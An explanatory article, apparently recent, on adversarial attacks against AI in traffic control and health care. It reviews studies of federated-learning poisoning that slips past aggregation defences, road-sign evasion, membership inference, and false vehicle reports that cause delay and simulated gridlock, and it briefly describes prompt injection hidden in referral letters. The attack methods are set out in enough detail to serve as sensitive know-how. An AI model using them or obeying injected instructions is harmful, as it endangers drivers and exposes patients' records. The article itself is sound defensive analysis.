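# Adversarial attacks on AI in traffic control and health care: gridlock, altered diagnoses and exposed patient records

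## What is an adversarial attack, and where do the warnings about gridlock and patient records come from?

An adversarial attack is the deliberate manipulation of what an artificial intelligence (AI) system receives or learns from, with the aim of making it err or disclose information. The systems discussed here learned their behaviour from data rather than following rules written by programmers. They include controllers that set how long a traffic light stays green, programs that forecast congestion, classifiers that look for disease in scans, and chatbots that answer questions from medical records. Training adjusts a model's parameters, a large set of numbers, until its outputs match the examples in the data. An outsider who can falsify those examples, or the inputs that arrive later, may be able to change the output without breaking into the computer. Researchers call the study of such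 attacks, and of defences against them, adversarial machine learning.

The warnings about gridlock and patient records both appear in *Protecting smart machines from smart attacks*, an October 2019 Princeton University article about the research group of the electrical engineer Prateek Mittal. The university wrote that adversarial tactics could, for instance, "trick a traffic-efficiency system into causing gridlock" or manipulate a health application into revealing patients' private medical history. These were hypothetical examples. In the three papers the article is based on, nobody attacked a traffic signal or a patient's record.

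### What the Princeton papers tested

In federated learning, many participants, such as phones or hospitals, train copies of one model on their own data and send a central server only the resulting changes to the parameters. The server averages these changes and never sees the data. *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2018) examines what a single dishonest participant could do. It uses Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of clothes and shoes in ten categories. The attacker tries to make the shared model label one particular image of a sandal as a sneaker while still performing well on everything else.

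The server averages the participants' changes, so with ten equal participants each change is multiplied by one tenth, and the nine honest changes outweigh the attacker's. To counter this, the attacker multiplies its own change by ten before sending it, which the researchers call boosting. After three rounds, the shared model classified the sandal as a sneaker with high confidence and still did well on ordinary images. The attack also succeeded in a second experiment, on a model that predicts income from census records.

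A server can detect boosting alone by testing each change on held-out images, where the attacker's version of the model would do badly. Bhagoji and colleagues then trained the attacker's model to stay accurate and to keep its change close to the average honest change from the previous round, and the attack passed checks on both. It also worked against Krum, an aggregation rule designed to tolerate faulty participants, which accepts only the change closest to its neighbours. Krum picked the attacker's change in 26 of 40 rounds.

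Another result in the same paper matters more for the traffic warning. In the Princeton article, Mittal described an adversary who injects false data into the reports that phones send to companies such as Apple and Google. For the nearest equivalent in the federated experiment, Bhagoji and colleagues added 1,000 mislabelled copies of the sandal to one participant's data, with no boosting. The attack failed completely, although they cite earlier work in which around 50 such examples were enough against a model with one central training set. The effect of false phone reports on a traffic model would therefore depend a good deal on how its operator trains it, and none of these researchers measured that effect.

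The road-sign experiment came closer to real driving conditions. Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues (2018), in *Rogue Signs*, altered traffic signs, company logos and blank discs so that a sign-recognition program would read them as traffic signs of the attacker's choosing. The program labelled one unaltered logo "bicycles crossing" with a confidence of 0.59, which is low enough for it to discard the result as a false alarm. It labelled the altered logo "Stop" with a confidence of 1.0. The team printed two signs of each kind as posters 30 inches square, fixed them to a pole, and drove towards them at about 16 km/h with a camera behind the windscreen. Among the frames in which the program detected a sign, it gave the attacker's label in 95.74% for altered traffic signs, 95.24% for altered discs and 56.60% for altered logos. The full account, *DARTS* (Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2018),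 reports averages over three runs of 92.82%, 96.51% and 52.50%, respectively.

Those rates are high, but they come from a test of six posters against a classifier that the researchers had trained themselves on German traffic signs. The Princeton article describes a vehicle slamming on its brakes at highway speed, whereas the experiment only produced labels on video frames. The researchers also point out that a self-driving car's other sensors might contradict a sign that makes no sense. A later paper, *bAdvertisement* (2022), tested a commercial driver-assistance camera, the Mobileye 630 PRO, with a printed lottery advertisement. The experimenters changed one of the winning numbers from 35 to 30, because the device recognises speed-limit signs for 30 km/h but not for 35, and showed that it could mistake a number in an advertisement for a road sign.

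The warning about medical histories comes from the privacy paper, *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (Song, Shokri and Mittal, 2019). It tested membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a given person's data helped to train a model. Its main finding was that training a model to resist manipulated inputs can make this inference easier. The tests used three standard image collections: Yale Face (faces), Fashion-MNIST again, and CIFAR10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles). The paper does mention a hospital, in a sentence explaining why membership might be sensitive.

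Both headline harms were illustrations, then. That doesn't make them false, but the evidence for them has to come from other experiments.

### The kinds of attack

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the reference vocabulary for this field. The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), separates predictive systems, which classify or forecast, from generative ones such as chatbots. It sorts attacks by when they happen and by what the attacker wants, controls and knows. The table lists the five kinds of attack that matter most for roads and hospitals, with hypothetical examples.

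| Attack | What the attacker does | Traffic example | Medical example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Changes the input to a finished model so that its output is wrong | A vehicle reports a false position to a working signal controller | Someone alters pixels in a scan before a classifier reads it |
| Poisoning | Corrupts the data or model updates from which a system learns | False phone reports enter the data behind a congestion forecast | Mislabelled scans enter a hospital's training set |
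| Backdoor | Plants behaviour during training that appears only when a chosen trigger is present | A controller gives one road a long green whenever a set pattern of arrivals occurs | A classifier reports "healthy" whenever a small mark sits in the corner of the image |
| Privacy attack | Extracts information about the training data or the model | Someone works out whether a driver's trips helped to train a travel-time model | Someone works out whether a patient's record helped to train a diagnostic model |
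| Prompt injection | Supplies text that a language model treats as an instruction although it comes from an unauthorised source | A public incident report carries a hidden instruction to the assistant that summarises reports for a control room | A referral letter carries a hidden instruction to the assistant that reads patient files |

A backdoor is usually a form of poisoning in which the attacker has to reach the training process and later put a trigger into an input. The sandal-to-sneaker example was poisoning without a trigger, since nobody altered the picture of the sandal.

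The taxonomy also groups attacks by whether they damage the availability of a service, the integrity of its outputs, or privacy. Fooling a signal controller with false inputs counts as an integrity violation because it makes the model work against its purpose. Newcomers may mistake this for an availability attack, since drivers lose the use of the road.

Most of these techniques come from laboratories, and the real cases that Vassilev and colleagues collect differ from them. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me counted more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face-recognition step with masks, deepfakes or photographs of other people. In a study of a commercial phishing-page detector, the attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without any elaborate computation. Known poisoning cases hit systems that kept learning after release, including Microsoft's Tay chatbot in 2016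 and Gmail's spam filter. None of the real-world evasion and poisoning cases they describe involves a traffic signal or a hospital. However, a congestion-forecasting system retrained on each week's reports would also keep learning after release, which is the feature that exposed Tay.

### How a small change flips an answer

Evasion has a compact mathematical form. Write *x* for the true input, *y* for the correct answer, *f* for the model and *L* for its loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The attacker looks for a change *d* that solves:

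maximise *L*( *f*(*x* + *d*), *y* ), subject to |*d*ᵢ| ≤ *e* for every feature *i*

The bound *e* limits how much any single feature can change. In a picture, the features are pixel values, and a small *e* is meant to keep the changes too slight for a person to notice.

A simple invented classifier can show how an adversarial attack works. It takes two measurements from a scan, *x*₁ and *x*₂, computes the score *s* = 2*x*₁ − *x*₂ − 0.5, and reports disease when *s* is above zero. For a patient with the disease whose measurements are (0.6, 0.5), the score is 1.2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.2, so the classifier correctly reports disease.

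Suppose the attacker can change each measurement by at most *e* = 0.1. Lowering the score raises the loss, so the attacker decreases *x*₁, which has a positive weight, and increases *x*₂, which has a negative weight. The best change is *d* = (−0.1, +0.1). The new score is 2(0.5) − 0.6 − 0.5 = −0.1, and the classifier labels the patient healthy. With the standard logistic loss, ln(1 + e⁻ˢ), where the e is the base of natural logarithms, the loss rises from about 0.60 to 0.74.

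The direction of a change matters as much as its size. If both measurements fall by 0.1, the score only drops to 0.1 and the diagnosis doesn't change. Random noise therefore does much less harm than a chosen change of the same size, and good performance on noisy data is weak evidence that a model can withstand attacks.

The largest possible shift in the score is *e* times the sum of the absolute weights, here 0.1 × (2 + 1) = 0.3. Any *e* above 0.2/3, or about 0.067, flips this patient's result. Images are so exposed because they contain many values, which can make this sum large. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If every weight had size 1, changing each value by a thousandth would shift the score by about 3, provided all the changes pushed the score the same way.

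Because a neural network has no single fixed set of weights to read off this way, an attacker with access to the model computes the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input raises the loss fastest. The attacker takes a short step in that direction, trims the result back inside the bound, and repeats.

A printed sign needs more than this, because distance, light and camera angle all change the pixels. Sitawarin and colleagues averaged the loss over many randomly tilted, brightened and resized copies of the sign, and restricted the change to the sign's surface. In a digital test on 1,000 traffic signs, random transformations undid 89.75% of the successful attacks made with an older method, but only 3.6% of those made with their method.

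The bound also has to fit the application. A limit on pixel changes makes no sense for a vehicle that sends a false position. The natural limits in that case are how many vehicles the attacker can imitate and whether their reported movements are physically possible. Vassilev and colleagues describe the same difficulty for attacks on network-security software, where methods borrowed from image attacks produce inputs that could not exist.

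### What the attacker knows

A success rate means little without a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. In the main sandal experiment, the attacker wanted one image mislabelled, controlled one participant in ten, and could see the shared model but not the changes the others were about to send.

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's internal parameters. Few outsiders would have them, but researchers study this case because it shows how a system performs against the strongest attacker. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks the parameters and can at most send inputs and read the outputs. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker who can't query the model can build a surrogate, a model that imitates the target, and design the input on that. The input often works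 on the target too, because models trained for the same task tend to make similar mistakes.

Attacks designed for one model transferred to another at very different rates in tests by Sitawarin and colleagues. When they took digital attacks designed for one sign classifier and tried them on a second, those using logos succeeded 14.28% of the time, compared with 85.71% on the original. In the drive-by videos, the second classifier accepted the attacker's label in 97.71% of detections for a decorated disc and 96.68% for an altered traffic sign, but those figures are for the best-performing poster of each kind, and both classifiers were trained on the same data. Sitawarin and colleagues justify their stronger assumptions about the attacker's access by noting that an attacker could buy or rent the car and study its classifier. That is plausible for a mass-produced car, but less so for a signal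 controller in a city's control room or a model that runs only inside one hospital.

Judging a defence also means considering an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the attack around it. Many published defences failed once someone tried this. One group, whose work Vassilev and colleagues cite, got around 13 of them.

### Added delay and gridlock

To test the Princeton article's warning about gridlock, we need to define gridlock and distinguish it from added delay. Added delay is the extra time vehicles spend waiting because of an attack. Gridlock occurs when queues block other lanes or junctions, so that vehicles cannot get through even when their light is green.

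Suppose an attack doubles the average wait at a junction from 30 seconds to 60. Drivers lose time, but each green light still lets some cars through, and the junction recovers soon after the attack stops. The effect is different if the queue keeps growing until it fills the block. A block 210 metres long holds 30 cars at 7 metres per car. The next car stops inside the junction behind and blocks the cross traffic, which starts to queue back towards another junction. Green lights no longer help because the cars have no empty road to drive into.

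To establish gridlock, an experiment would have to model the length of the queues and the space they fill, and show that vehicles with a green light failed to move. A percentage increase in average delay is not enough, because gridlock is a much stronger claim than longer delays.

### Three different losses of medical privacy

The phrase "reveal patients' private medical history" is just as vague. It could refer to any of three harms, which differ in what attackers gain and what they must already have.

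The mildest privacy leak is usually learning that someone was a patient, through an attack called membership inference. Song and colleagues measured this attack on images of faces, clothes and everyday objects. The attacker already has data about the person and learns that the developer used it to train the model. Membership may reveal little if the training data came from a general hospital, but it effectively reveals a diagnosis if the data came from a study of people with a rare disease.

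Reconstruction goes further, since the attacker recovers the content of the training data, or something close to it, from the model. Some methods produce an image that only resembles a typical member of a category. With a face-recognition model that image might show a recognisable person, but with a chest X-ray model it might not match any particular patient. Other methods recover actual training examples under demanding conditions. Vassilev and colleagues describe one in which the attacker already has information about every training example except the one to be recovered.

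In the last kind of harm, the attacker obtains the record itself. A hospital's chatbot may have permission to look up patient files to answer questions, and an attacker who can steer the chatbot may get it to reveal a file. This can happen even if the model has memorised nothing and the patient was not in any training set, because the failure is in controlling who may request which document. This is the plainest reading of the Princeton warning, but also the furthest from the experiment behind it, in which an attacker could learn at most whether the model had trained on a particular picture.

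## How did one car's false reports jam a simulated junction?

A single parked car that reported a false position and speed could block a whole approach to a simulated road junction, as Chen, Yin and colleagues at the University of Michigan showed in *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control* (2018). They targeted the Intelligent Traffic Signal System (I-SIG), a system sponsored by the US Department of Transportation that times green lights using messages broadcast by approaching cars.

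Engineers wrote I-SIG's rules, and the system searches for the signal timing that gives the least waiting under them. It doesn't learn from data. The experiment still matters for AI controllers that rely on the same messages, because a false message corrupts the traffic data before either kind of controller uses it to set the lights. Measuring how strongly a learned controller reacts would require separate tests.

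### How I-SIG plans the greens

A connected vehicle repeatedly broadcasts its location and speed by radio. A broadcast received by roadside equipment is called a V2I (vehicle-to-infrastructure) report. At an I-SIG junction, a small computer called a roadside unit collects these reports from cars within about 300 metres and uses them to set the order and length of the green lights.

Traffic engineers divide the signals at a junction into phases, each controlling one movement. A typical four-way junction has eight phases, four for left turns and four for traffic going straight. The signal hardware enforces a minimum and a maximum green time for every phase, so a false report can't hold a light green forever or remove a green that has already started. I-SIG groups the phases into stages. One stage serves the first road, the next serves the crossing road, and then the cycle repeats.

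At the start of each stage, I-SIG sorts the cars into a table with a column for each phase and a row for each second until arrival, from 0 to 130. Each cell holds the number of cars. An algorithm called COP (Controlled Optimization of Phases) then looks for the plan with the least total delay. It estimates each car's delay as the gap between when the car will reach the stop line and when the queue in front of it will have cleared. COP skips any phase that no car needs. I-SIG applies only the first stage's green times and the next stage's order of phases, then plans again from fresh reports.

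### What the attacker could change

Chen and colleagues assumed that there is one attacking car at the junction and that it has a genuine digital certificate. They also assumed that the certificate system USDOT designed, in which every message carries a signature, works perfectly. Because the signature identifies the car that sent a message, the attacker can't impersonate other cars. The attacker can falsify only the location and speed in the car's own messages, which the signature doesn't verify.

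The attacker is either the car's owner or someone who has compromised its electronics. The car doesn't need to be in traffic. In the simulation, it could be parked at a petrol station beside the junction. Chen and colleagues also assumed that the attacker knows the junction's layout and signal settings, receives the same broadcasts as the roadside unit, and can run I-SIG's planning software on a laptop. This is close to a white-box attack, which is a fair assumption because USDOT released the software as open source.

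I-SIG ignores any report from outside the junction's mapped area. When every car is connected, one false report from inside that area can add only one car to one cell of the table, which leaves 131 × 8 = 1,048 possibilities. The researchers could try all of them, whereas an image allows far too many possible changes for an attacker to test each one.

They did this on 873 snapshots from three separate hours of moderate traffic at a generic four-way junction, run in VISSIM, a commercial traffic simulator. For each snapshot, they ran the planner once without a false report and once with each possible one. They left the false car out of the delay count and kept the report that delayed the real cars most.

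### The last car to arrive

With every car connected and I-SIG on its default settings, the most damaging false report raised total delay by 68.1% on average, and at least one possible false report added delay in 99.9% of the snapshots. This surprised the researchers because COP weighs the delay of more than 100 cars, so one more should hardly matter. They traced the effect to how far ahead COP was planning.

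COP can in principle plan as many stages as it takes to serve every car, but the plan has to be ready within the minimum green time, usually five to seven seconds, and roadside units are slow. I-SIG's developers told Chen and colleagues that planning two stages took 1.2 seconds or less in 95% of cases, whereas three stages took more than three seconds. They considered that too risky, so they set the default to two. This was a sensible choice when cars reported truthfully, because two-stage plans then caused only 6.5% more delay than five-stage plans.

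A two-stage plan gives each phase one green. I-SIG ranks plans first by how few cars they leave unserved, then by delay. A car due very late must therefore get through during its phase's one green, however long other cars have to wait. If that green reaches its maximum length, the plan also lengthens the greens before it.

As an invented example, suppose the real queue on the main road clears in 15 seconds while 20 cars wait on the cross street. A false report adds a car supposedly due on the main road in 40 seconds. A two-stage plan holds the green for 25 extra seconds, which adds 20 × 25 = 500 car-seconds of waiting on the cross street. A longer plan could leave the late car for the main road's next green. That car might then wait 50 seconds, far less than the 500 car-seconds, so the lights would change on time.

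The share of snapshots with this weakness fell most sharply at four stages, which are enough to give every phase two greens. With five stages, the worst false reports added 11.5% to total delay rather than 68.1%. Most of the remaining harm came from requests for a phase that COP would otherwise have skipped, which wasted at least seven seconds of green on an empty lane.

The 68.1% increase in delay more than cancels the benefit of I-SIG. If the total delay without I-SIG is 100, the 26.6% reduction that Chen and colleagues cite brings it down to 73.4. The attack raises it to 73.4 × 1.681, or about 123.4, which is 23.4% more delay than without I-SIG.

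That calculation combines figures from two settings. The 26.6% comes from the system's concept-of-operations document, and the 68.1% comes from the Michigan team's generic junction, where they used COP's own estimate of delay rather than the simulated movements of cars. The percentage increase also looks more dramatic than the actual wait. Delay rose by an average of 1,079 seconds per snapshot, or about 11 seconds per car across roughly 100 cars.

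The exhaustive search sets an upper limit that a real attacker might not reach, because trying every option would take about eight minutes on the laptop the researchers had in mind, and the attacker has around five seconds before the next plan. But once the researchers understood which reports caused the delays, the attack needed fewer than four trials per plan on average and increased delay by 68.0%.

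### A queue of cars that do not exist

Faster roadside computers would make longer plans possible, but longer plans wouldn't fix another weakness of I-SIG, which appears when some cars have no radio. COP performs much worse if fewer than about 95% of cars are connected, because it plans without counting the cars that lack radios. Chen and colleagues cite a USDOT estimate that reaching 95% would take 25 to 30 years after the government required the radios in new cars.

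For this long transition, I-SIG runs an extra algorithm, EVLS (Estimation of Location and Speed), which fills in the missing cars before COP starts. EVLS finds the stationary connected car farthest from the stop line in each lane and assumes that the queue extends from the line to that car. To estimate the number of cars in the queue, it divides the queue's length by 6.56 metres, the space it allows for one car and the gap to the next.

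If the last stationary car in a lane is 20 metres back, EVLS counts three cars. A false report of another stationary car 131 metres back in the same lane raises the count to 20. COP gives the 17 nonexistent cars as much weight as real ones, so it lengthens the green light for that lane while real drivers wait at red.

In the snapshots, phantom queues raised total delay by 32% to 35% on average. The increase was similar whether 25%, 50% or 75% of cars were connected, and whether COP planned two stages or five. When COP plans more stages, it can reasonably postpone one late car, but a queue of 17 still looks worth serving at once.

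### How the approach became blocked

The snapshots measured the effect of one false report on one plan. To see what happened when the attack continued, Chen and colleagues modelled a real junction, which their project page, *Congestion Attack on CV-based Traffic Signal Control*, places near the University of Michigan campus. They used the junction's map and signal settings, filmed the traffic there from 4 to 5 pm on 16 May 2017, and counted the cars in each lane by hand. VISSIM simulated an hour of this traffic three times for each experimental setting, and the attacker could send a false report every time I-SIG made a plan. This time, the researchers measured delay from the movements of the simulated cars.

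The table shows the increase in total delay. The two-stage results come from the late-car attack. The five-stage results come from phantom queues when some cars lacked radios, and from false reports that opened skipped phases or extended green lights by a few seconds when every car had one.

| Share of cars connected | Two-stage planning (default) | Five-stage planning |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.7% | 4.8% |
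| 75% | 61.7% | 181.6% |
| 50% | 64.2% | 193.3% |
| 25% | 46.2% | 133.2% |

Planning further ahead almost removed the harm when every car was connected, but roughly tripled it in mixed traffic. The harm grew there because a five-stage plan can postpone real cars to a later green, and another false report may postpone them again before that green arrives. A two-stage plan has no later green to move them to, so the damage didn't accumulate in the same way.

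Left-turn lanes are short, and at this junction they filled first. The queue of turning cars spilled into the lane beside it and blocked cars going straight, which formed a long queue too. COP was now working with more than 80 cars in the through lanes, some real and some phantom, and it gave the left turn only its minimum green time. Few cars could turn, so the spillover lasted. When some of the waiting cars moved into the turning lane, others took their place and blocked the road again.

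In one run with 75% of cars connected, the northbound approach first became blocked after 1,125 seconds, a little under 19 minutes. It cleared ten minutes later, jammed again within a minute, and kept clearing and jamming until the end of the hour. Nearly 600 vehicles arrived during that period. About half needed almost three minutes for a trip that normally took 27.7 seconds, and about 22% needed more than seven minutes. At least one approach became blocked in every run that combined phantom queues with five-stage planning.

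The queue of turning cars blocked other lanes, and a green light didn't help drivers stuck behind it. This meets the earlier definition of gridlock, at the scale of one junction. The 68.1% increase only measures added delay, so it doesn't meet that definition.

The two results also come from different versions of the system, although the paper's summary gives them one after the other. The 68.1% figure comes from the default two-stage planner with every car connected. The gridlock required a mix of connected and unconnected cars and a five-stage planner, which I-SIG's developers had ruled out as too slow for the roadside units of the time. On the default settings, the attack made drivers wait longer, but the researchers report no comparable build-up of queues.

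### What a single junction leaves out

The researchers tested the attack only in simulation, using one junction and one hour of afternoon traffic. They explain on their project page that they had neither the budget nor an ethical way to put hundreds of real cars through a jam.

The simulation's borders matter most for the gridlock result. On the eastbound side, the model stops 220 metres from the junction because another junction is close by. On a real street, a long enough queue could block that junction too, which is how gridlock spreads across a district. This could make the real outcome worse than the simulated one, but the simulation can't show whether it would happen. The simulation also gives drivers no other street to turn into and includes no traffic engineer, who could make the outcome much milder by noticing the queue and putting the lights back on a fixed timetable.

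Chen and colleagues suggest, based on a calculation, that a ten-minute trip through a series of junctions could take more than two hours for the slowest 22% of vehicles. For that to happen, someone would have to attack every junction on the route, since one car can affect only one junction, and the same driver would have to be among the slowest 22% each time. A jammed junction also lets fewer cars through to the next, which might shorten the queue there. They didn't simulate such a route, so the two-hour figure is a guess.

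### What became of I-SIG

When the study came out, I-SIG seemed likely to be used on real streets. USDOT had awarded more than $45 million to connected-vehicle pilots in New York City, Tampa and Wyoming, and the Michigan project page described I-SIG as "currently under deployment" in New York City and Tampa. Chen and colleagues reported their findings to USDOT's pilot office and to both cities.

Balke and Simek (2022), in *Connected Vehicle Pilot Deployment Program Independent Evaluation*, found that the Tampa team could not make I-SIG fully operational during the main operating phase, and listed it as "planned but not deployed". They also report installation delays, equipment problems and a pandemic that reduced traffic. The project had too few connected cars as well. USDOT's *Connected Vehicle Pilot Deployment Program* (2018) shows that Tampa was already seeking money for video detectors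 so that the signal control system could detect enough of the traffic. According to Frey (2022), in *Connected Vehicle Pilot Project Review*, an average of 270 participants an hour drove through the pilot area in the morning peak, spread over 48 roadside units.

The main phase ended in September 2020, according to USDOT's *Piloting Connected Vehicle Technology in Tampa's Central Business District* (2025), and an extension with Honda, Hyundai and Toyota followed. The team still hoped to get I-SIG working during the extension. But the review Frey presented near the end of the extension counts warnings, avoided crashes and radio messages, and has no result for I-SIG. The whole pilot closed in November 2022, according to Mass Transit's *Tampa Hillsborough Expressway Authority concludes THEA CV Pilot project* (2022).

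According to USDOT's undated page *New York City (NYC) DOT Pilot*, New York had planned to equip about 8,000 vehicles and to run a version called I-SIGCVDATA as its only application for improving traffic flow. USDOT's *Connected Vehicle Pilot Deployment Program (2024 Update)* (2025) reports about 3,000 city fleet vehicles and 12 buses. The pilot's radios used a standard called DSRC (Dedicated Short Range Communications), and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US regulator of radio spectrum, had reassigned part of the band they used. A transition plan published through USDOT therefore moved the New York project to a shutdown state from 4 January 2022.

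DSRC is being phased out. The FCC's *Second Report and Order* (2024) set the technical rules for its replacement, a cellular-based standard called C-V2X, and an FCC notice (2025) allows existing DSRC roadside units to operate only until 14 December 2026. Kapsch TrafficCom (2026), an equipment maker, announced in January that it had the first roadside unit certified under the new rules. Changing the radio standard doesn't remove either weakness, because both come from how the planning software uses the position a car reports, and a car can still report a false position over C-V2X.

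Work on the software behind I-SIG has continued since the pilots ended. I-SIG came from a larger package called MMITSS (Multi-Modal Intelligent Traffic Signal System), which a team led by the University of Arizona developed and tested. Arizona's transport department, ADOT, names MMITSS as the signal system for its test bed in the community of Anthem and plans to extend the site. In California, researchers at Berkeley worked on new adaptive features for MMITSS until March 2023, according to *MMITSS Phase III Extension for Additional Enhancements* (2024), published by Caltrans, the state's transport department. Caltrans is now paying for clearer code comments and a user manual, in a project due to finish on 31 December 2026, according to its *Connected and Automated Vehicle (CAV) Application Development* (2025). Chen and colleagues tested the release available to them before 2018, so their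 percentages may not apply to these later versions.

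## Can traffic signals that learn from experience be deceived?

False reports can also mislead signal controllers that learned from experience, at least in simulation. The attacker needs to know less than in the attack on I-SIG, where the Michigan team assumed the attacker had a working copy of the planning software, but needs more control over the reports. At a simulated junction in Cologne, an attacker who knew nothing about the controller raised the average wait from about 5 seconds to between 17 and 28 seconds by always reporting the longest queue the experiment allowed on one road.

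### How a controller learns to set the lights

Engineers gave I-SIG a rule for comparing plans, whereas a reinforcement-learning controller learns its own rule by trial and error, usually in a simulator. At each step, it receives a description of the traffic (the observation) and chooses what the lights do next (the action). It then receives a score (the reward) based on how the traffic changed. Training adjusts the controller's parameters so that actions followed by high rewards become more likely. Researchers call the resulting rule a policy, and they call the method deep reinforcement learning (DRL) when the policy is a neural network.

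*A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control* (Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman, 2026) targets a controller of typical design, which runs a four-way junction with two signalled lanes from each direction. Its observation consists of 16 numbers, which give the number of cars queueing in each of the eight lanes and how long the first car in each queue has waited. Every ten seconds the controller picks one of eight phases, each a set of movements that can go together without conflict. At the I-SIG junction, by contrast, a phase is a single movement. If the controller keeps the current phase, traffic gets ten more seconds of green, but if it switches, the first three of those seconds are yellow.

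Let *W* be the total time that the first cars in the queues have waited, in seconds, and *Q* the total number of queueing cars. The reward for one step is:

*r* = (*W* before − *W* after) / 200 + (*Q* before − *Q* after) / 40

If a green light reduces *W* from 120 to 80 and *Q* from 18 to 14, the controller receives a reward of 40/200 + 4/40 = 0.3. If it gives the green to an almost empty road instead, and both totals grow by those amounts, the reward is −0.3. Training aims to maximize the sum of future rewards, with each step counting 1% less than the one before. A reward 100 seconds away still counts about 90% as much as an immediate one, so the controller can learn to accept a short wait now to avoid a long queue later.

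During training, ten cars in the observation always meant ten cars on the road, so the controller never received a false report of a queue. Saleh and colleagues then froze its parameters and sent it false reports.

### One false queue in Cologne

The test ran in SUMO (Simulation of Urban Mobility), a widely used traffic simulator, with the layout and traffic of a real junction in Cologne. The attacker controls the report from one road into the junction and can add false cars to the queues in its two lanes, up to a fixed number per lane. A limit of ten per lane allows 20 false cars in all. The attacker can't hide real cars or change the reported waiting times or the reports from the other roads.

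In this black-box attack, the attacker sees only the traffic on one approach to the junction and which phase is running, and uses that to train a surrogate model of the controller. The surrogate predicted the controller's choice 79% of the time, compared with 99% for a surrogate that also had data from the other roads. At each step, the attacker uses the surrogate to look for the false queue most likely to make the controller choose a different phase.

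The table gives the average wait in seconds over eight simulated runs. Without an attack it was 5.3 seconds.

| How the attacker chose the false queue | Up to 10 false cars per lane | Up to 20 false cars per lane |
|---|---|---|
| With a surrogate that saw one approach | 15.4 | 27.2 |
| With a surrogate that saw all four approaches | 16.7 | 26.7 |
| Always the maximum, with no surrogate | 17.5 | 28.4 |
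| At random | 9.8 | 16.2 |

The attacker did not need the surrogate to cause delay. In a separate comparison at ten cars per lane, even white-box access made little difference. An attacker who used the controller's own parameters, but could still only add cars to one approach, produced a wait of 17.0 seconds, compared with 16.4 seconds with the surrogate.

In the scan example in the first section, the attacker had to know which measurement to raise and which to lower. Here the rules of the experiment allow only increases, which happen to be harmful. A surrogate can still help an attacker who wants to send fewer false reports, or to choose between delaying everyone and getting a green light for one road.

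The delay comes from the extra green time given to the attacker's approach road. Its light was green 46% of the time with no false cars, 66% with ten per lane and 72% with 20. A real queue shrinks once its light turns green, which makes the controller more likely to switch to another road. The attacker adds the false cars again at every step, so their queue never clears and the controller keeps giving green time to a road that may be nearly empty.

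Saleh and colleagues found that the false reports made the lights change less often, so extra time wasted on yellow does not explain the attack's effect. The controller switched phase at 82% of its decisions without an attack and at 54% with ten false cars per lane, and the share of time spent on yellow fell from 25% to 16%.

The extra green time therefore delayed drivers on the other three roads. With ten false cars per lane, their average wait rose from 3.2 to 14.8 seconds, while the wait on the attacker's approach fell slightly, from 2.2 to 1.7 seconds. The overall average of 15.4 seconds is higher than both because it also counts cars outside the eight controlled lanes. A driver could use the same false report to save a little time or to delay everyone else.

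The relative harm was greatest on quiet roads. When Saleh and colleagues cut traffic by a fifth, 20 false cars per lane raised the average wait to 7.1 times its normal value, compared with 3.2 times when they increased traffic by a fifth. This makes sense, since 20 false cars make up a larger share of the total when traffic is light.

The main results come from a controller that was easier to fool than most. When the team trained five more controllers from different random starting points, the ten-car attack worked on all of them, raising the average wait from 5.4 to 11.9 seconds, and to no more than 13.3 for any of the five. The 15.4 seconds in the main results is therefore probably too high an estimate for controllers of this design. The study is also a preprint and covers only one junction.

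How realistic the attacker is depends on how a city collects its reports. One compromised device could be enough if it reports the queue for a whole approach. If the system counts messages from individual cars, the attacker needs a separate identity for each false car. Saleh and colleagues don't claim that one car with one certificate could pass for ten. The Michigan attacker needed only one certificate because I-SIG filled in the rest of the false queue.

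### How much of the benefit was lost

A fixed timetable doesn't use reports, so false ones can't affect it. At the Cologne junction, the average wait under a fixed-time plan was 38.9 seconds. Without an attack, the learned controller cut this by 33.6 seconds. The surrogate attack erased 30% of that saving with ten false cars per lane and 65% with 20, while always reporting the maximum of 20 erased 69%. Even then, the average wait was still shorter than under the fixed-time plan.

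Only one attack made the learned controller worse than the timetable, with an average wait of 56.4 seconds. In that test the attacker had the controller's parameters and could raise or lower any of the 16 numbers, which could hide real queues on other roads, something a car with a radio can't do. When a white-box attacker could only add cars, the average wait was 17.0 seconds, so the results depend heavily on which changes the researchers allow.

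The comparison with a fixed timetable overstates the learned controller's advantage, though, because many signals already adjust their green times when detectors in the road sense a car. Engineers call this actuated control. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026), researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology found that a learned controller reduced average delay by 11–32% compared with well-tuned actuated signals, depending on the traffic movement.

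An attack could easily erase a lead of that size. If the actuated signal causes 100 units of delay and the learned controller causes 68, a 47% increase in the learned controller's delay wipes out its advantage. For a lead of 11%, an increase of about 12% is enough. In Cologne, the ten-car attack almost tripled the average wait. The two studies used different junctions and measures, and false radio reports might not affect a signal that relies on detectors in the road. Still, under attack, the learned controller could plausibly perform worse than a good conventional signal, even though it beat the timetable.

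None of this amounts to gridlock. Saleh and colleagues report average waits and don't show queues that blocked other lanes or kept cars from moving on green. Their controller also had simpler timing than most real signals. As they describe it, it could choose the same phase repeatedly, whereas the signal hardware at an I-SIG junction enforces a maximum green time. A similar limit might reduce the harm in Cologne, but they didn't test one.

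### Drivers who cheat to save time

A driver who attacks traffic signals may care more about shortening their own trip than about causing a jam. Qu, Tang and Ma (2021), in *Attacking Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control Systems with Colluding Vehicles*, let 30 of 493 simulated cars cooperate to cut their own waiting time. The cars drove through a SUMO model of Monaco with 30 signalised junctions, where learned controllers shared information with neighbouring controllers. The study assumed that each colluding car carried several certificates, which let it pose as up to ten cars.

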